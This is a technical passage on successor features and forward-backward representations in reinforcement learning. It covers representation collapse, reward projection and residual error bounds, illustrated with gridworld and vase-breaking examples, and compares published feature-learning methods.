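A learning algorithm might try to find φ and ψ together by minimizing the error in the successor Bellman equation, the squared length of φ(s, a) + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a). This is not enough by itself, because the equation doesn't include the reward and, by the reverse construction, every ψ has some φ that satisfies it exactly.

In the simplest solution, φ is the same vector c₁ everywhere and ψ is the same vector c₂ everywhere. The error is then zero whenever c₁ = (1 − γ)c₂, as Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*. In the gridworld, φ = (1, 1) and ψ = (4, 4) satisfy this, since 1 + 3/4 × 4 = 4. Every action then has the same Q-value under any weights, so the agent has no basis for choosing. Researchers call it representation collapse when a network maps all inputs to the same vector, or nearly so. Scaling φ to length 1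 doesn't prevent it, because a constant vector can have length 1.

Algorithms usually compute the error on sampled transitions, which makes the problem worse because the sampled ψ(s′, a′) varies even when ψ is exactly right. For the gridworld's true successor features, the squared error for going right averages 1/4 under the careless policy, because the next meal in the thicket may be an apple or poison. The constant features have an error of 0. An algorithm that adjusts the features as well as ψ to reduce this error can therefore move away from the correct answer.

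Chua and colleagues also saw this collapse to a constant solution during training. When they trained an agent with the successor Bellman error on images of a two-room grid world, the cosine similarity between its successor features for different inputs rose towards 1, and the agent performed poorly.

Training φ to predict rewards does not always prevent collapse. In environments where nearly every reward is 0, features close to zero predict nearly every reward correctly, so training on the reward error can shrink φ towards zero. Chua and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this happened.

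### Training on rewards and values

The method that Chua and colleagues propose drops the successor Bellman error and uses two others:

L_w = ½(r − φᵀw)²

L_ψ = ½(r + γ max ψ(s′, a′)ᵀw − ψ(s, a)ᵀw)²

The first is the regression of rewards on features. The second is the standard Q-learning error with ψᵀw in place of Q, and its maximum is over the next action a′. The encoder, the part of the network that processes images, outputs a vector of 256 numbers. This vector, scaled to length 1, is φ for the state that the action leads to. Another network takes the unscaled vector and w and outputs ψ for each action.

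The reward error adjusts only w, because a stop-gradient makes the training software treat φ as a constant when it differentiates that error. The Q-learning error trains ψ and the encoder. Constant features and constant successor features no longer minimize the two errors, because they cannot match rewards and values that vary.

Chua and colleagues compared this agent with a standard deep Q-learning agent, with successor-feature agents that used other safeguards or random features, and with an agent that learned its features before the task began. All the agents received only images as input, and each comparison used five random seeds. The agents went through a sequence of two tasks twice, with one million steps per task in two-dimensional mazes and five million in a three-dimensional environment with four rooms. In the four rooms, the first task gave a reward of +1 for a green box and −1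 for a yellow one, and the second task swapped these rewards.

The new agent matched or outperformed the others, and in simulated robot control it outperformed every agent it was compared with. In a slippery version of the four rooms, where a random action sometimes replaced the chosen one, the other successor-feature agents failed to learn the second task once the probability of a slip reached 0.3. Removing the stop-gradient made learning worse. These results are good evidence that the method avoids collapse and learns useful behaviour in simulators.

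Chua and colleagues also claim that minimizing their two errors yields true successor features, as minimizing the successor Bellman error does. The algebra does not support this in general, because both errors depend on φ and ψ only through their products with w, and so do not constrain them in directions orthogonal to w.

For example, a gridworld agent with φ = (apple, poison) and w = (1, −1) acts optimally, eating only apples if it enters the thicket. Its values are 2 for going left and 4 for going right. If the network outputs ψ = (Q, 0) for every action, ψᵀw is correct and both errors are zero. But ψ for going left is then (2, 0), which predicts no poison, although the true counts are (3, 1). A network flexible enough to output (3, 1) can also output (2, 0), so something other than the two errors, such as the shared encoder or the training path, would have to rule out (2, 0).

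Some evidence suggests that the learned ψ reflects the environment's dynamics. Chua and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network to reconstruct the exact successor representation of a maze from each agent's ψ, and the error for their method was consistently low. This shows that ψ contains the information needed for the reconstruction, but not that ψ is the successor feature of φ, because a nonlinear decoder could do the same with any vector that identifies where the agent is.

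Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Successor Uncertainties*, had earlier kept the successor Bellman error alongside the reward-prediction and Q-learning errors. That ties ψ to φ in every direction, which rules out the example with (2, 0). They note that the Q-learning error would be redundant if the other two errors reached zero, but adding it improved performance. Leaving sampling noise aside, the induced features φ_f of the reverse construction have zero error on all three, because they satisfy the successor Bellman equation and predict the reward exactly. Janz and colleagues also require φ to have length 1 and no negative entries. In the example with 100 state-action pairs, the length requirement adds 100 equations, which still leaves most of the 910 dimensions.

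### Later remedies

One of the oldest safeguards requires the features to retain enough information to reconstruct the input. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the version that Kulkarni and colleagues used in deep successor reinforcement learning in 2016, in which a decoder g has to recover the state from φ(s). Training minimizes (r − φᵀw)² plus the squared difference between s and g(φ(s)), and learns ψ separately. This rules out constant features, because no decoder can reconstruct different states from the same vector. But an invertible change to φ doesn't increase the reconstruction error if g undoes it. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, agents with this safeguard struggled when the image showed the whole maze from above, where successive images differ by only a few pixels.

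Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, keep the two errors and the stop-gradient but let the environment drift, for instance by gradually changing the mass of a simulated robot's body. They add a mechanism that stores successor features at several speeds of change, which worked better on successor features than on Q-values. They also advise reading w as parameters that combine features into a reward prediction, not as a task label. This fits the algebra better, because φ keeps changing in their setting and w may have to change with it, even though the reward rule is fixed.

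*Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026), a computer vision paper, proves that for a network trained to predict its own next embedding (its internal vector for an image), a constant embedding reaches the lowest possible error with or without a stop-gradient. The stop-gradient changes how training proceeds, so it may steer a network away from a constant embedding, but it does not change which solutions are optimal. A low training error is therefore weak evidence that such a network has learned anything. In the method of Chua and colleagues, the varying rewards and values exclude constant solutions, and the stop-gradient only makes training more stable.

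Other recent work avoids the problem by not learning φ. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) takes the features as given, notes that its training error could make learned features collapse, and leaves joint learning for future work. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) computes the features as eigenvectors of the environment's transition matrix. If P^π multiplies an eigenvector by λ, then (I − γP^π)⁻¹ multiplies it by 1/(1 − γλ), so each successor feature is its own base feature times a constant. The agent learns only w, by regression on immediate rewards.

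This choice makes each set of weights unique, but the weights for reward differ from those for Q. Reward is a sum of the eigenvectors with weights w, and Q is a sum of the same eigenvectors with each weight multiplied by 1/(1 − γλ). With γ = 3/4, the multiplier is 4 for a feature that never changes (λ = 1) and 1 for a feature whose expected value at the next step is always zero (λ = 0). Someone who mistook the Q weights for the reward weights would overstate how much the reward depends on slowly changing features.

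Using eigenvectors also reduces the choice of span. If a transition matrix for 100 state-action pairs has 100 different eigenvalues, only finitely many ten-dimensional spans contain their own successor features, whereas a single Q-function left 810 dimensions of choice. However, most reward functions lie in none of these spans.

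## What happens to a reward the features cannot express

Suppose the apples in the gridworld's orchard are rotten and give a reward of 0, while an apple anywhere else still gives 1 and a poisonous berry still gives −1. No weighted sum of the apple and poison features equals this reward, because the apple feature is 1 for good and rotten apples alike. Regressing rewards on features still returns a weight vector, but the vector doesn't show that the fit is poor.

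### The projection and the residual

The regression finds the weights with the smallest average squared error over the data, E_ρ[(r − φᵀw)²]. At the minimum the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, so E_ρ[φ(r − φᵀw)] = 0. Solving for w gives the formula that Ollivier's agents use, here with a subscript to mark which reward the weights belong to:

w_r = E_ρ[φφᵀ]⁻¹E_ρ[φr]

The inverse exists if the features are linearly independent on the data. The function φᵀw_r is the projection of r onto the span, which is the closest reward to r that the features can express when closeness means average squared difference under ρ. The part left over is the residual reward:

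e = r − φᵀw_r

At the minimum, the product of the residual e with every feature averages to zero over the data. Changing the basis does not change the projection or the residual, because both depend only on r, the span of the features and ρ.

The formula is still standard. For example, *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to turn a new reward into a policy index for agents that learn from images. Forward-backward representations compute the same projection in other coordinates. Touati and colleagues point out that with a finite number of dimensions, the resulting policies are exactly optimal only for rewards in the span of B.

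In the gridworld with rotten apples, suppose half of the apples in the data come from the orchard. The agent never eats an apple and a poisonous berry on the same step, so each weight is the average reward for its feature, and w_r = (1/2, −1). The residual is −1/2 for an orchard apple, +1/2 for any other apple and 0 for a poisonous berry.

### How far off the values can be

A Q-function adds up rewards, so it splits in the same way as the reward:

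Q_r^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)ᵀw_r + Q_e^π(s, a)

The last term is the value that π would have if the residual were the only reward. The successor-feature estimate omits it. For the careless policy in the gridworld, going left has ψ = (3, 1) and an estimated value of 3/2 − 1 = 1/2, but its true value is −1, because the agent eats one poisonous berry and then only rotten apples. Going right has ψ = (2, 2) and an estimated value of 1 − 2 = −1, but its true value is 0. The agent therefore goes left when going right is better, even though its successor features are exact and the regression was done correctly.

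The size of the missing term has a simple limit. No step can contribute more than the largest absolute value of the residual, and the discounted steps sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so

|Q_e^π(s, a)| ≤ max|e| / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.1 per step can shift a Q-value by up to 0.1/0.01 = 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so a small error in the reward can shift the Q-value by a tenth of that maximum. In the gridworld, the largest possible shift is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. Eating in the orchard reaches this limit because the residual there is −1/2 at every step.

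The damage a residual does depends on how it is distributed across states and actions. A constant residual of 0.1 shifts every Q-value by 10 at γ = 0.99 but changes no decision, because it adds the same amount to every action's value. A residual with the form of potential-based shaping, c(s) − γE[c(s′)], also changes no decision, for the same reason. The gridworld's residual is harmful because it has opposite signs on the two routes.

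A good fit on the data does not rule out a large error either, because the regression minimizes an average under ρ, while the limit uses a maximum over everything the policy might do. If one step in a thousand in the data has a residual of −4 and the others have none, the average squared residual is only 0.016. But the true Q-value of a policy that repeats the rare step forever is 4/(1 − γ) below its estimate, a gap of 16 at γ = 3/4 and 400 at γ = 0.99. Optimization makes such policies more likely when the rare step is convenient, because the agent's estimated reward for that step is too high.

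### A penalty for breaking vases

Suppose a room contains apples and vases, and the true reward is apple − 4 × vase. Eating an apple gives 1, and breaking a vase gives −4. The agent has a single base feature, which is 1 when it eats an apple and 0 otherwise. With this one feature, the projection formula reduces to the average reward over the steps on which the agent eats an apple.

Suppose the data come from somebody who sometimes broke a vase, but never while eating an apple. Every apple step has a reward of 1, so the weight on apples is +1. The readout omits the penalty, which leaves a residual of −4 on every step that broke a vase. The agent then chooses between two routes to an apple. One breaks a vase and reaches the apple after one step, and the other goes around the vase and reaches it after two. With γ = 3/4 the estimated values are 3/4 and 9/16, so the agent breaks the vase, although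 the true value of that route is −4 + 3/4 = −3.25.

Suppose instead that the data come from someone clumsier, who also broke a vase on half of the apple steps. Half of the apple steps then have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of −3, so the weight on apples is −1. A reader who treats the weights as the agent's values would conclude that the agent dislikes apples, although the true reward for an apple is +1. The weight correctly predicts the average reward on apple steps in this data, but it misstates what apples contribute because it includes part of the penalty for the broken vases.

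If q is the share of apple steps on which a vase also broke, the weight is 1 − 4q.

| Share q | Weight on apples | Residual, apple without a broken vase | Residual, apple with a broken vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | −4 (not in the data) |
| 1/4 | 0 | +1 | −3 |
| 1/2 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| 1 | −3 | +4 (not in the data) | 0 |

Every row has the same environment and true reward. The rows differ only in how the data collector behaved, and this alone moves the weight from positive through zero to negative.

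The agent's behaviour goes wrong too. With a weight of −1 it avoids all apples and earns 0, although a careful policy that ate an apple at every step without touching a vase would earn 4 at γ = 3/4. The estimate for that policy is −4. This error of 8 is the largest the limit allows, because the policy's residual is +2 at every step.

Statisticians know this as omitted-variable bias, and the general formula is short. If the true reward is φᵀw + χᵀu, where χ holds the features that the agent lacks and u their weights, the regression returns

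w_r = w + E_ρ[φφᵀ]⁻¹E_ρ[φχᵀ]u

The second term shifts each weight according to how the missing features occur together with the included ones. It is zero when E_ρ[φχᵀ] is zero, as it is for q = 0. The weights on the included features are then correct, and the decomposition only omits the missing features. If we add the vase count as a second feature, the regression returns (1, −4) for any q below 1, as long as the data contain a broken vase. If every apple step breaks a vase and no other step does, the two features are identical on the data, and the regression can determine only that their weights sum to −3.

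Touati and Ollivier acknowledge this limitation of forward-backward representations. They write that some information about the reward is necessarily lost and that any reward "uncorrelated to B" counts as 0. If the reward consisted only of the vase penalty, the index E_ρ[rB] would be the zero vector and every action would have an estimated value of 0, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Because the index is linear in the reward, an agent given apple − 4 × vase would receive the same index as an agent given apple alone, and the two would behave identically.

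"Uncorrelated" in their remark has to mean that the average product of the reward and each feature is zero, whereas the usual statistical meaning subtracts the averages first. In the data with q = 0, apples and broken vases never coincide, so their correlation in the usual sense is negative, but the penalty still vanishes from the weights. It no longer vanishes if we add a constant feature that is always 1. Suppose a vase breaks on a tenth of the steps without an apple. The regression then gives the constant a weight of −0.4 and apples a weight of 1.4. The readout is correct for apple steps and gives −0.4 for every other step, whether or not a vase broke. The penalty now appears in the weights as a general penalty for not eating apples, so the agent still has no reason to go round a vase.

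### Why every reward is linear in some features

Adding the vase count fixed the example, and the same fix works for any reward, because the reward itself can serve as a feature. This is why Barreto and colleagues call the linear form unrestrictive. But with φ = r the weight is always 1, whether the reward is for apples, vases or anything else, so the weight contains no information about the agent's goal.

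To reuse successor features, an agent has to fix φ before it sees the next reward. The requirement that rewards be linear in φ then limits which rewards it can express, because d features span at most d dimensions of a space with one dimension per state-action pair.

Ollivier calculated how much of a random reward this loses on average, for rewards that are either independent Gaussian noise at every state-action pair or a single reward placed at a random pair. With N pairs, and rewards scaled so that their average squared size is N, the average squared size of the residual is N − d for every choice of d linearly independent features. In the gridworld, any two such features keep on average 2/5 of the squared size of a random reward and lose 3/5, whether they count apples and poison or something else. (Ollivier states the result for the Bellman error of the estimated Q-function, which is the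 residual with its sign reversed.) The average residual on random rewards therefore can't be used to choose between sets with the same number of features. Real tasks are not random, however, and a designer who knows what they will involve can choose features that fit them far better than this.

### A bound for generalized policy improvement

The agents so far evaluate one policy. An agent with several stored policies can still use them on a reward outside the span, and Barreto, Borsa and colleagues proved how far it can fall short. The original guarantee covered only rewards that φ can express. Theirs covers any reward r in the same environment, by way of a stand-in reward r_i that the agent uses to compute its Q-values:

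max|Q* − Q^π| ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( max|r − r_i| + min_j max|r_i − r_j| + ε )

Q* is the best achievable value under the true reward r, and Q^π is the value under r of the policy that generalized policy improvement produces. Each maximum is over all state-action pairs.

The term max|r − r_i| is the reward mismatch, the largest difference between the true reward and its stand-in. It equals max|e| if the agent uses the projection as the stand-in. The next term measures how far the stand-in is from the nearest reward r_j for which the agent has already learned an optimal policy, so it is zero if the agent has already solved the stand-in task. The last term, ε, is the largest error in the stored policies' Q-values on the stand-in task. Such errors can arise, for instance, when a network learns ψ imperfectly.

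The mismatch term has a factor of 2 because the proof changes the reward from the true r to the stand-in r_i and then back. The first change shifts the best achievable value by at most max|r − r_i|/(1 − γ). Under r_i, the other two terms bound how much worse the agent's policy is than the best one. Changing the reward back to r shifts the value of the agent's policy by at most max|r − r_i|/(1 − γ), which is the bound on Q_e^π given earlier.

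With γ = 0.99 and a mismatch of 0.1, the agent can therefore fall short by up to 20, even with a perfect policy for the stand-in task. The bound is useless for the vases, where a mismatch of 4 and γ = 3/4 give a bound of 32. Rewards there lie between −4 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 5/(1/4) = 20.

The bound holds for every stand-in in the span, and the projection does not always give the smallest bound. If nine-tenths of the apples in the gridworld's data come from the rotten orchard, the regression gives apples a weight of 0.1, and the largest residual is 0.9, for a good apple. A weight of 0.5 would fit the data worse but give a tighter bound, because the largest residual would be 0.5. The largest residual matters because the bound has to hold for policies that seek out the good apples.

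Barreto, Borsa and colleagues took the bound to suggest that performance should degrade gradually as the reward moves away from the span, and they tested this in a three-dimensional room with four types of object. A task assigns a reward to each type. Their agent learned its features from the rewards of four base tasks, which in one version were 1000, 0100, 0011 and 1100, where each digit is the reward for one type. These features can only express tasks in which the third and fourth types have the same reward. They then tested the agent on tasks where the two rewards differ. If the data contain both types equally often, projecting a task that rewards the third type with 1 and the fourth with −1 gives a weight of 0 on their shared feature, so the agent is indifferent to both types.

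Performance dropped on some tasks, but the restriction generally did not have a strong effect. This agrees with the bound but is a fairly mild test, because the agent could still correctly represent and earn the rewards for the first two types. Omitting a feature with a penalty as large as the one for vases would be a harder test.

The same paper also warns that an agent can fail even when the reward is inside the span. If the designers replaced the positive rewards of the base tasks with negative ones, the features would span the same rewards. But the best policy in every base task would then be to stand still, and an agent that combined only those policies would do poorly on a task with positive rewards. The mismatch term is zero here, and the loss comes from the distance between the new task and the tasks already solved.

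### Whose reward lies outside the span

So far, the reward outside the span has been the one in the data. How someone reading the weights should interpret a residual depends on whether it comes from the agent's training reward, the reward of a later task, or a reward the designer intended but never wrote down.

If the training reward lies outside the span, the outcome depends on how the agent learns ψ. An agent that learns ψ by the successor Bellman equation obtains the values of the projection and ignores the vases. An agent that trains the product ψᵀw on observed rewards, as Chua and colleagues' does, can learn values that include the penalty. By the reverse construction, its ψ is then the successor feature of other features instead of φ, and these predict the whole reward. Such an agent avoids the vases, but its reward readout φᵀw is still +1 for apples and 0 for everything else. Anyone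 who inspected only the readout would conclude that the agent is indifferent to breaking vases. The mismatch can be detected without reward labels, because ψᵀw minus its discounted expected value at the next step should equal φᵀw, and here it differs from φᵀw by exactly the residual.

Some agents combine the two kinds of training. One version of the agent in the three-dimensional room learned a new ψ for each test task, with a weight of 1 on the Q-learning error and 0.1 on the successor Bellman error. When the reward lies outside the span of the features, no ψ can bring both errors to zero. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues saw the successor error fall during training on their test tasks, so they accepted the result as valid successor features.

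If a later task's reward is outside the span, the agent's ψ can still be correct, and the error comes from regressing that reward on the features. An agent with a policy index then follows the best policy for the reward's projection onto the span, because the guarantee that Touati and colleagues restate for these agents covers only rewards inside the span. Anyone with samples of the new reward can compute the size of the regression residual on them.

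A small residual does not guarantee good values, however. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of an agent trained to make a simulated two-legged robot stand. In all three, the predicted rewards rose with the actual return of a trajectory. In the version trained directly on images, the predicted values followed the return less closely than in the other two, and the agent received less reward. They attribute this to poor successor features. The comparison covers a single task, and its rank correlations give little information about the size of the residual, but it illustrates that the mismatch term and ε can vary separately.

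The hardest case to notice is an intended reward that is not a weighted sum of the features. The training reward may still be one, with zero residual on every step of the data, even though no feature represents something the designer cares about. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, study agents that train on a proxy for a true reward they never observe. In their simulated pandemic response, the proxy has terms for infections (weight 10), the level of restrictions (0.1) and the smoothness of changes (0.01). The true reward has a fourth term, for political cost, also with a weight of 10.

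Liu and colleagues train agents to do well under the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. One version considers every such reward function, and the other considers only weighted sums of the proxy's features. The linear version did best when the test rewards used those features. When the test rewards also used features from the true reward, it did worse, while the unrestricted version's performance hardly changed. Assuming a linear reward helped only when the list of features was complete. The linear version also produces worst-case weights, which they recommend for diagnosing a flawed proxy. Those weights can reveal a badly weighted term, but not a political cost missing from the list.

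Their correlation covers only the steps that a chosen reference policy takes, and the true reward can be anything on other steps. If the people who collect the data in the room with the vases never break one, the rewards apple and apple − 4 × vase are equal on every step in the data and have a correlation of 1. Adding a vase feature does not help in this case, because the feature is 0 throughout the data and the regression cannot determine its weight.

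A designer who knows about the vases can add the penalty by hand. Touati and Ollivier did this for forbidden places in a maze by subtracting a multiple of B at each forbidden place from the index for the goal, and their agents reached the goal while avoiding those places. This requires somebody to name what is forbidden and a B that has learned to tell those states apart from harmless ones. To learn that, B needs training data that include the forbidden states.

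## Which rewards a learned span covers, and how it can be widened

Someone who knows about the vases can add a vase feature. An agent that learns its features before anyone sets it a task doesn't get this help, so the rewards it can later express depend on how many features its designers have it learn and what training signal shapes them.

### Why some rewards always fall outside

To get the values right for every possible reward, an agent needs at least as many features as there are state-action pairs. Zheng and colleagues prove this for forward-backward representations by comparing ranks. With N pairs, the expected discounted visits from each pair to each pair form the N × N matrix (I − γP^π)⁻¹, which is invertible, so its rank is N. Dividing each column by that pair's frequency in the data doesn't change the rank. A forward-backward representation with d features has to reproduce the divided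 matrix as the product of an N × d matrix and a d × N matrix. That product has rank at most d, so d must be at least N. The gridworld needs five features. An environment with continuous states needs infinitely many, which no neural network can output.

Zheng and colleagues show that with fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted optimal Q-values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. A forward-backward agent turns a reward function into d averages, one for each entry of B. Requiring every average to be zero puts d conditions on the N numbers that make up a reward function, so if d is below N, some nonzero reward function meets them all. For that reward, as for the vase penalty, the agent's index and all its estimated values are zero. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 multiplies the true optimal values by 1,000 but leaves the estimates at 0.

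In the gridworld, suppose the two entries of B are apple and poison, and half of the apples in the data come from the orchard. A reward of c for an orchard apple, −c for any other apple and 0 for poison averages to zero for both entries, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction, although going left is worth 3c and going right is worth at most −c.

The errors can be arbitrarily large here because rewards can be. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, an estimate of 0 is off by at most 1/(1 − γ). So the theorem rules out an agent that is right about every reward, but it gives little information about the loss on the tasks people are likely to set, which depends on what the span contains.

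### Why a larger span is harder to train

Increasing d helps the span cover more rewards. In Touati and Ollivier's 2021 maze experiments, 25 dimensions blurred reward functions that 75 dimensions resolved. But agents with a policy index train on made-up tasks, typically by drawing a random weight vector of length 1 and improving the policy for the reward it defines. They learn little from a task on which all policies earn about the same.

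Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, calculated how much the choice of policy matters on these random tasks. They describe each policy by the discounted total of each feature that it collects from the start, and take the covariance matrix of these vectors across all policies. If its eigenvalues are λ₁, …, λ_d, the variance in return between policies, averaged over the random tasks, is

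(λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d

One argument is that the sum has a ceiling because the features are bounded, so the average goes to zero as the number of features, d, grows. If the sum is 1, the average is 0.04 for 25 features and 0.01 for 100. Most random directions in a large feature space are combinations of features that no policy can change much, and the small differences that remain get lost in training noise.

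One method takes stretches of recorded behaviour, adds up the discounted features along each one, and uses the total, scaled to length 1, as a training task. This raised performance on new tasks by 20% on average across several environments and base methods. It changes which rewards within the span the agent trains on, but doesn't widen the span. The agent may still do poorly on a reward inside the span if nothing in the data resembles the behaviour that reward calls for.

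Zheng and colleagues examine a different difficulty: in a forward-backward representation, F describes policies that are themselves defined by F, so each update to F changes what it should describe. For a single fixed policy, every Bellman update brings any two candidate solutions closer together by at least a factor of γ, which guarantees convergence to one answer. Zheng and colleagues prove that the forward-backward update lacks this property. The standard convergence proof therefore fails, but whether training converges remains an open question.

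Their one-step variant learns F and B for just one policy, the one that collected the data, and picks the actions with the highest F(s, a)ᵀz for each task. They tested both versions in an environment with three states, small enough to compute the true values. After 100,000 training steps, the original method still had an error of about 0.04 in its visit ratios, while the one-step variant's errors fell below 10⁻⁷ within 40,000 steps. The gap is partly due to the methods' different targets, since the values of one fixed policy are easier to learn than those of a best policy for every task. The variant improves on the data-collecting policy only once, so it can fall short where a task takes several rounds of improvement. It also has d dimensions like the original, so the rank limit still applies.

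### Comparing ways to learn features

For a given d, the rule that produces the features matters a lot. Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten successor-feature agents, each using a different method to produce its base features. All of them trained without rewards on recorded data from three exploration methods. They were then tested on 13 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot. The agents computed their weights from 10,000 reward samples, or directly from the goal in the maze, and acted without further training. Each agent had 50 features, or 100 in the maze, and the researchers repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

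Forward-backward representations reached, on average, 81% of the score of TD3, a standard algorithm that trained on the same data with the rewards included. Laplacian eigenfunctions, which are features that change as little as possible from one step to the next while remaining distinct from one another, came second at 74%. The other methods, including autoencoders, next-state predictors and contrastive learning, did well in some environments and badly in others. Random features did surprisingly well on the four-legged robot.

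The maze shows that a faithful description of the state can have a poor span. The state is already the agent's position (x, y), so an autoencoder would add no information. With x and y as features, the agent can express only rewards of the form ax + by. These are highest at an edge or a corner, so no choice of weights makes the middle of a room the most rewarding place.

Sine and cosine features do much better. In the ring of twelve states from Touati and Ollivier's paper, a reward of 1 at one state and 0 elsewhere has only a sixth of its squared norm in the span of a sine and a cosine. Its projection onto that span is a wide hump that peaks at the target state, and the best policy for this projected reward also takes the shortest route to the target. Touati and colleagues point out that these two features let the agent reach every state on a ring of any length, and that a grid needs only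 one sine and one cosine per direction.

They also suggest why factorizing long-run visits works better than factorizing single steps. In a physical system the state changes little from one step to the next, so all the important eigenvalues of P^π are close to 1 and a model with few dimensions cannot separate them. Over the long run, an eigenvalue λ becomes 1/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.99, eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.9 become about 50 and 9, so a model that can keep only one of the two features fits clearly better with the slower one.

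The ranking of methods has varied. Zheng and colleagues found that published results on the same benchmarks disagreed, so they reimplemented seven methods and tested them in ten domains. Their one-step variant was the best or within 5% of the best in five domains. In each of the other five, one of two methods that learn a kind of distance between states scored highest. On the two-legged walker, for example, one of these two scored 619, compared with 400 for the original forward-backward method and 379 for the one-step variant.

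In the results table, the one-step variant scores 1.4 times as high as the original on average, while the abstract reports a gain of 24%. The ten ratios do average about 1.4, but the mean falls to about 1.2 without the four-legged robot and a robot arm, where the gains were largest. The 2023 comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of features matters than that any particular choice is best.

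### The best features for an unknown task

All these methods choose features by an indirect criterion. Ollivier instead derived which features give the highest average return on a random task, for three kinds of random reward. Two are the Gaussian noise and the single randomly placed reward from his calculation of the average residual. The third is a random number of rewards, with random sizes and signs, placed at random pairs. The best features are the same for all three.

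The result assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy π₀. To keep it close, Ollivier subtracts from the reward T times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities depart from those of π₀, and takes T to be large. His formulas ignore terms of order 1/T².

Under this assumption, the gain over π₀ depends on the advantage function, which is the Q-value of an action minus the average Q-value that π₀ gets in the same state. If A is the true advantage function, Â the estimated one, and ‖·‖² the average square over the data, the gain in return is proportional to

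‖A‖² − ‖Â − A‖²

An error that raises the values of all actions in a state equally is therefore not penalized. The best d features are the d mutually orthogonal reward functions whose advantage functions are largest relative to the size of the rewards.

An environment with two rooms, A and B, illustrates this. At each step the agent stays or crosses to the other room, and π₀ picks between them at random. There are four state-action pairs, so every reward function is a weighted sum of four: a constant, "here" (+1 in room A, −1 in room B), "stay" (+1 for staying, −1 for crossing) and "next" (+1 if the action leads to room A, −1 if it leads to room B). With γ = 3/4, the Q-function of "here" under π₀ is here + 3/4 × next, because after the next step the rooms are equally likely and the expected reward is 0. Only the second term depends on the action, so the advantage function is 3/4 × next, and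 its squared size is 9/16, or about 0.56. The table below gives the results of the same calculation for other features.

| Two base features | Average squared Bellman error | Gain over π₀ (relative units) |
|---|---|---|
| stay; 3/4 × here + next | 2 | 2.56 |
| here; next | 2 | 1.56 |
| constant; here | 2 | 0.56 |
| constant; here − 3/4 × next | 2 | 0 |

The last pair of features is useless because neither a constant nor here − 3/4 × next, a case of potential-based shaping, can change a decision. The average squared Bellman error is still 4 − 2 = 2 in every row, as follows from Ollivier's formula for the average residual. The formula holds because each independent direction in the space of reward functions has the same average squared size, and d features remove d of them.

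Even knowing the future rewards would therefore not help anyone find good features by minimizing this error. Ollivier notes that standard Q-function training does not strictly minimize it, and suggests that this "might be a blessing".

Shaping rewards form a space with one dimension per state. If the features span every reward function orthogonal to that space, the projection discards only shaping, and the agent finds the best policy for every reward. The number of features needed is the number of state-action pairs minus the number of states. This is 2 in both the two rooms and the gridworld, where exact values require 4 and 5 features respectively. The reduction shrinks as the number of actions per state grows, and is only a tenth with ten actions in every state.

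For deterministic environments, Ollivier expresses the best features explicitly in terms of the Laplacian Δ = I − γP^π₀. As γ approaches 1, they are the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues of Δ⁻¹ plus its adjoint with respect to the data distribution. These features capture differences in reward between distant parts of the environment. When γ is 0, the best features capture differences between actions in the same state, since only the immediate reward counts.

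Laplacian eigenfunctions, which came second in the comparison by Touati and colleagues, come from Δ plus its adjoint, without the inverse. The two recipes generally give different features, but they agree when, for example, every transition is as common in the data as its reverse. That condition fails when the state includes a speed, because going back would require reversing the speed in a single step. Still, Ollivier thinks forward-backward representations and Laplacian eigenfunctions may have done best because they come closest to the optimal features, which is plausible but untested. He gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features, and it is unclear how far the result extends to agents that depart far from π₀.

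### Features from training rewards or from the state

Designers often have examples of real tasks and can use the rewards from those tasks as features, as Barreto, Borsa and colleagues did. This gives stable training signals but limits the span to combinations of those rewards. *A Case for Representation-Based Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, by Bagot, Mets and colleagues, illustrates the limit with coloured boxes. If an agent trained to reach red boxes and green boxes, no combination of the two rewards describes reaching a blue one.

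Bagot and colleagues trained two kinds of agent to move a simulated two-joint robot arm to five target positions. One used the five training rewards as its features. The other learned 32 features that had to predict the rewards, reconstruct the state and predict the next state. The agents then faced eight new positions and eight tasks that rewarded speeding up or slowing down the joints. The two kinds of agent did as well as each other on the training tasks and the new positions. On the speed tasks, the agent using the training rewards failed, while the one with learned features performed strongly.

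The speed tasks suited the learned features, though, because the state consists of two angles and two speeds, and the features had to encode speed to reconstruct it. When Bagot and colleagues removed the reconstruction and prediction objectives, the features hardly responded to speed and could not predict the speed rewards. In Touati and colleagues' maze, by contrast, no weighted sum of the state variables fits a goal reward well. These features therefore widen the span towards rewards that are simple functions of the state, and a designer still has to judge whether the later tasks will have such rewards.

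Learned features also bring back a training problem. They change while the agent learns to predict their sums, and the resulting policy changes the data from which they are learned. Bagot and colleagues limited this problem by stopping the successor-feature error from changing the features. Without that step, the agent did poorly even on its training tasks.

*Robust Successor Features* adds features for transition probabilities to the reward features, so that an agent can cope with changes in how the environment responds to its actions. On a grid benchmark with new combinations of rewards and dynamics, the method's policy accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features. Rewards still have to be weighted sums of the reward features.

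### Rewards that are not weighted sums

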